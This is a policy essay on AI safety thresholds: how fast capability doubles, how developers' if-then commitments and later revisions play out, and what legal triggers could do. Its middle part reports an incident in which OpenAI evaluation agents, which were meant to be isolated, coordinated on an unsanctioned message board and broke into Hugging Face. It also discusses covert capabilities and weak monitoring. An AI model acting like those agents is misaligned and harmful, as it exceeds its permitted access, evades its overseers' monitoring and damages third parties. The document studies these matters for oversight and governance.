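A developer can argue that a model is safe because it would not do harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it lacks the ability. Lack of ability is usually the easiest to support. In its August case on misalignment, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.

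Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

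Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent but could not investigate the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' finding is still informative because the report was Anthropic's own attempt to make the case.

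The pattern is at least a year old. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 when it agreed that the risk was very low. The argument was reasonable both times, and Anthropic acknowledges that such an argument suits the stage when the risk is only just plausible.

But an argument from weakness expires, and one can estimate when. If a model stands at X and the argument fails at H, the time left is

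T × log2(H/X)

where T is the doubling time. At half of H and a four-month doubling time, the case holds for four months, which is shorter than the longest gap that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. Reviews take time too. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, almost four months after the date the section covered. On the recent trend, capability had nearly doubled by then.

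The estimate assumes steady growth, but Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A safety case that depends on a model's limited capabilities should therefore include the date after which nobody should rely on those limits, and the safeguards it will depend on from then on. If METR is right about the monitoring, those safeguards were not yet strong enough in summer 2026.

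### Remedies and their costs

Stating thresholds in doublings would make the margin visible. A developer could commit to act three doublings below H, so that nobody has to recognize that being 12% of the way to danger leaves little time. Anthropic's sixfold buffer worked this way, but the company dropped the buffer because it could not measure it. A margin in doublings is most useful for quantities developers can count, such as effective compute or task length, though they would still have to work out how those quantities relate to danger.

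A trigger based on a forecast avoids some of this. The developer commits to act when it expects to reach H within the lead time, and it can base that forecast on tests, trends and its own training plans. Anthropic's wording about expected progress and Google DeepMind's alert threshold are both steps toward this approach. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result, and a company under commercial pressure can choose a slow trend for its forecast without lying.

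Honest forecasters can make the same mistake, as the AI experts of April 2026 apparently did when they used a seven-month doubling time. If protections take 14 months to prepare, a developer that made this error would wait until capability reached 25% of H before starting. At the true four-month doubling time, capability would reach H eight months later, six months before the protections were ready. Using the fastest of several recent estimates, ideally from outside forecasters, would guard against this but cause more false alarms.

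Testing more often is a simpler remedy, but Anthropic found that a three-month schedule lowered the quality of its tests. Developers could instead run cheap automated tests every month or with each large increase in effective compute, and do the full assessment only after a worrying result. In the example with reports every six months, a monthly screen would cut the lead time from 14 months to nine and raise the trigger from 9% of H to 21%. Tests should also become more frequent when growth speeds up, because in six months capability grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months and eightfold if it doubles every two. A screen only helps while its tasks are hard enough, so some of the money saved on full assessments would have to go into new tests.

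Building protections in advance saves the most time where construction is slow. If Anthropic prepared them early and needed only two months to deploy them, the lead time with reports every six months would again be nine months. With monthly screening as well, the lead time would be four months, and the trigger could rise to 50% of H. The company pays for this preparation whether or not the danger comes, and it may build the wrong protections, because its designers have to guess how a future model will be misused.

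Developers also need to check that their protections are running. The Next Web reports that the filters Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 did not run on a large set of contractors' chats until April 2026. Anyone who calculated the margin during those 11 months by assuming the protections were complete would have been wrong. A drill before the threshold is reached, in which staff try to get around the protections everywhere the model runs, might have found the gap, and it would cost little compared with building the protections.

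None of these remedies removes the need for the others. Better forecasts are of little use if the tests have saturated, and frequent tests save little time if the protections take two years to build. Starting construction early is the only remedy that helps much with the slowest protections. Shortening the testing interval helps more with fast protections such as filters, because the interval makes up more of their lead time.

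### The burden on harmless models

Early thresholds catch models that could not hurt anyone. A trigger at 9% of H fires 14 months before the danger arrives even if growth continues as expected, and if capability levels off first, the danger never arrives. Meanwhile, the developer has diverted engineers, and filters may have turned away biologists with legitimate questions. The burden may be greatest for smaller developers. Anthropic recommends that regulators spare them unnecessary work when deciding who must provide a risk analysis.

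Much of this objection rests on confusing the start of work on protections with their imposition. The formula sets when the work must begin, and does not require restrictions on the model that set off the trigger. Users of a model at 9% of H need not notice any change, and the developer can stop building the protections if later tests show that growth has ended.

The distinction does not hold in two cases. A model whose weights anyone can download will stay available while others improve it, so its developer has to judge it by what it could become. The same applies to stolen weights, so developers need security earlier than they need filters. In these cases, precautions do place a real burden on harmless models. Whether that burden is justified depends on how bad it would be to act too late. For the weapons that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, a period of unnecessary security would be a much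 smaller loss than acting too late.

The objection is strongest against a threshold that stops development altogether. A needless pause costs a company far more than a needless filter, and people who have experienced several false alarms will be slower to believe the next one. A developer should therefore use the lowest triggers to start testing and building safeguards, and pause only on stronger evidence. This works only if the building starts when the low trigger fires, because otherwise the pause is the only protection left.

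## Whether a crossed AI threshold leads to action

A low trigger does not protect anyone if the people in charge never declare that a model has crossed it, or if they change the rule once it has. An if-then commitment must specify who declares the crossing, what happens if the tests are unclear, who may change the rule, and what happens to a developer that breaks it. AI developers have mostly kept these decisions for themselves. In the two clearest cases so far, they acted when the response was manageable. Anthropic rewrote its policy after concluding that it might not be able to carry out the later steps.

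### Anthropic acts without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the filters and security controls it had planned for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. The model had done well enough in tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the dangerous capability.

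Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to act by default as though the model had crossed that threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

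A rule that required proof of danger might still not have triggered any action. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time such studies ended.

The default was also easy to follow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need the protections. The filters blocked only a narrow range of weapons-related content, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests cleared the model. If the protections had not been ready, version 2.2 would have required equally safe temporary measures. If those were impossible, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if it could not secure them. It would also have had to pause training any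 model at least as capable. Anthropic has never had to take those steps.

One of the requirements became easier to meet just before it applied. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. These insiders are employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may be correct, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard or lowered it to meet the deadline.

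### OpenAI's pause and the break-in

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also led to action before the evidence was conclusive. In early August, the company paused some of its work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had confirmed Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

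*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but let only selected testers use its full cyber abilities. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released the model by 4 September. The commitment had caused a delay of about four weeks. OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, that the new safeguards were good enough, and that the pause could end.

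In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI does not appear to have agreed in advance on how to respond to a break-in by one of its models. Its framework sets thresholds for models' capabilities rather than for incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it. Afterwards the company made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system checks every token (a small piece of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused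 about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes further steps on security, monitoring and alignment. They may prevent another break-in, but OpenAI chose them only after the harm was visible.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. At the time, its model Astra was at one of the framework's thresholds. According to a Korean account, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), OpenAI based Astra's rating on the existing second version. The company therefore does not seem to have moved this threshold before applying it, though nothing outside OpenAI prevented it from doing so.

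### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's earlier policies implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped this. It separates the protections that Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes the ASL-3 protections, which were already in place. The second includes security against theft by states, which Version 2.2 had required for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

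In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

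The company gives several reasons for the change:

- Its tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that risks were either low or high, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had begun to put competitiveness first.
- A single company might be unable to build the strongest protections. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".
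- If careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the remark.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because a declaration would have led to very expensive protections or a pause. This is a serious flaw in any commitment that a company polices itself. Version 3 weakens the incentive by reducing the consequences. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let someone else declare the crossing.

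The earlier policy had a threshold for AI that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company had struggled to rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6. Later in February 2026, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the lower threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It had already promised to publish similar reports for its strongest models. The change spares Anthropic the most at the higher threshold, because the old policy required security against states there.

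### The dispute over the promise to pause

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He treats this as a question of trust.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

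The exception had broadened. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, so a single leading competitor with weaker protections could release Anthropic from its promise to pause.

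In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky and a commenter discussed how to read his 2024 primer, which described commitments to delay development "if needed". Karnofsky wrote that his essays had always presented such commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. The commenter called this a good point but quoted the primer and found it strange to interpret its wording as meaning that a company would delay only if others did too. The text gives some support to both readings, which is a good reason to state an exception as prominently as the promise it limits.

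Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". They suggest Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, or board approval for models above a certain capability. It could have kept either promise whatever its competitors did.

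Even a promise that a company might break has some value, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and may attract regulators. Williams and Freund acknowledge that a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is less likely to have that effect.

### Warning signs that have already passed

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should act as if they had made their if-then commitments years ago. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if AI appears deceptive or misaligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or becomes somewhat agentic (able to pursue goals by itself). AI models have since done all or nearly all of this. The essay concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and companies have put them in place.

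People can measure each step of AI progress correctly and still get used to it, so that a result that would have alarmed them in 2020 seems normal by 2026. Better forecasting cannot solve this problem, but people can recover their old standard by asking what they would have agreed to earlier.

But nobody made the 2020 commitment. The essay's warning signs were chosen after they had appeared, and someone else could write an equally plausible list of signs that have not. A threshold that a company did set in advance is more informative. In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required the stronger safeguards.

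This supports the usual reply to the essay, that some early warning signs were poor evidence of danger. Many people now use AI agents for ordinary office work, so "somewhat agentic" would have been a bad reason to stop all development. The essay's answer is that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, rather than wait until it is definitely dangerous. That standard suits a precaution that causes little disruption, but almost any useful ability looks potentially dangerous to someone.

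One weakness of the reply is that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that a sign was harmless, any more than an almost empty pond shows that the lilies have stopped growing. The sign about containment has also become more convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. That sign would have justified preparation, such as monitoring every internal evaluation, long before it justified a pause until researchers agree, which might never end.

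When developers choose a warning sign, they could record what they think it indicates and what evidence would change their minds. This could prevent some of these arguments, and outsiders could check a later revision against the original reasoning.

### Triggers in law

Companies that break voluntary commitments face no penalty except a loss of reputation. Laws can add other penalties, but they differ in how much evidence of danger the authorities need before they can act.

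The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, decide what they will accept, and estimate when a model will reach the next level. They cannot go ahead with a model if the risk is unacceptable. The European Commission can demand protections if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when they suspect a model poses a concrete risk.

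California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no capability threshold at which a developer must halt a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. They must publish any significant change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. They must also report serious safety incidents and, as Williams and Freund note, send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

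Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

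| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off action | Unacceptable risk under the company's criteria, or serious concern after an official evaluation | The company's own framework | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Company first, then Commission | Company | Court |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal from the market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Blocking the model |
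| Can it act before harm is visible? | Yes | Only if the company's framework does | Yes, but probably only at the last moment |

On paper, the European rules are the best suited to early action, because a "serious and substantiated concern" can exist while capability is still well below the dangerous level. But the power to take a model off the market is of little use against a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly it will use them.

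SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. The fines are small for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which together earned $1 million about every 17 minutes at the end of 2025.

The draft bill would require a government to prove an imminent catastrophe. In the cases where developers have acted, a government would have failed that test in court, even with all the evidence the companies had. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, and in early August 2026 OpenAI could not show that Astra was. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous.

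Blocking a model requires less lead time than building protections, so a late order could still be useful if courts were fast. If a case took two months and capability doubled every four months, the government would have to file when capability reached 71% of the dangerous level. It would also have to convince a judge that capability not yet dangerous soon would be. Judges may underestimate how soon, as Teichman and Zamir feared they would with other early measures.

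The law can do more once harm is visible. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit like this can deter other companies, but it comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe that cannot be undone.

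### Action unless the developer shows safety

The ASL-3 activation is the best evidence for making protection the default. Less conclusive tests delay protections if the developer must first prove danger, but bring them forward if it must prove safety to go without them. Requiring proof of safety also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, since a convincing result would free it from the protections.

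The disadvantage is that the precautions can last a long time. Version 2.2 warned of a "substantial period" in which a model might not be demonstrably close to a threshold, yet Anthropic would be unable to rule out the risk. A company can tolerate this for a narrow filter that it can remove later, but a long halt to development is much harder to accept and gives the company a strong reason to change the rule. A default is therefore more likely to hold if its first steps impose little burden and the company is already building the protections for the next threshold.

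### Outside declaration

An outside body would not lose sales by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. For now, the company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop the model. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, with board and Trust approval if the argument relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway.

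An independent body can still act slowly. American bank supervisors were independent of the banks and had legal powers, yet many waited until the banks were beyond rescue. Outside reviewers also need access and time. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in that time. An outside body therefore needs its own deadline, and the protections should apply by default if it has not cleared the model by then.

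### Changing a threshold when a model is near it

Developers have good reasons to revise their rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that waiting for mature methods could take decades, so companies should publish imperfect commitments early and improve them often. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument is still sound for new and untested rules. If Anthropic had been unable to revise its 2023 threshold, it would have been stuck with its misjudgement about models that copy themselves.

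The same freedom lets a company raise a threshold just before it would have to act. A simple safeguard is to make any change that weakens the rule wait at least the lead time before taking effect, while stricter rules take effect immediately. With a lead time of 14 months, the parts of version 3 that loosened Anthropic's promises would have taken effect in April 2027. The company could still correct its mistakes, but not in time to escape a threshold it was about to reach.

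Anthropic requires only that its board approve a change to its policy after consulting the Trust, and that the company publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A compulsory delay before a change takes effect would be more credible if it were required by law, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary policy. But Karnofsky points out that laws are much harder to revise than company policies, since every change can reopen the political fight. Legislators could write the procedure for changing a threshold into law and let a regulator set the number.

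### The Climate Change Committee as a model

Britain's Climate Change Committee shows how expert advice can make it harder to abandon a long-term target. The Climate Change Act 2008 set up the committee to recommend a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period. The government must set each limit about 12 years ahead, and if it chooses a different limit from the one recommended, it must publish its reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament each year on progress, and the government must reply.

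Under the Act, the government may change a limit only if circumstances have changed significantly since it was set, and only after taking the committee's advice. When ministers adopted the limit for 2023 to 2027, they promised to review it in 2014. The committee found no significant change that would justify loosening the limit, and the government did not change it.

The committee cannot force ministers to adopt the policies needed to meet a limit, and ministers have often done less than it advised. The courts provide some pressure. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements. However, Parliament can repeal the Act.

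An AI committee would have to work much faster than the climate committee, because at a four-month doubling time, capability doubles three times between annual reports. It would also need access to unreleased models, whereas the climate committee can rely on published emissions figures. It could publish the latest doubling time and its estimate of how long protections take to build, then recommend a trigger every quarter. The recommendation would take effect unless ministers or a regulator rejected it within a month and gave reasons.

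A committee of specialists would help with forecasting because it would calculate the compound growth and keep the estimates up to date. It would also make delay more embarrassing, since ministers would have to reject its advice in public. But its forecasts could still be wrong, like those of the AI experts who used an old doubling time in April 2026.

### Failures of foresight and failures of incentive

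OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents looks like a failure of foresight, meaning one that a better forecast would have prevented, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated the model. His statement does not show that exponential growth bias was the cause, since he did not say how the company had reached its estimate.

The information was also available. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Incentives may also have contributed. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so a company that assumes its model is harmless saves a lot of money. OpenAI accepted this cost after seeing the attack, which suggests that a correct forecast might have persuaded it earlier.

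Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause may have been a different kind of failure. The company rewrote the policy because it expected its models to reach the higher thresholds. A more accurate forecast would not have changed its view that competitors would keep developing AI if it paused.

Debiasing can help only with the first kind of failure, and it could make the second kind worse. Suppose two developers have equally capable AI, and each doubles its capability every four months. If one pauses for nine months, its competitor will be 4.8 times as capable by the end. An executive who extends the current slope in a straight line would expect only 2.6 times. Correcting the bias would show this executive that the danger is closer, but also that pausing alone would leave the company further behind. The executive would have less reason to fear a pause if the same rule applied to the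 competitor.
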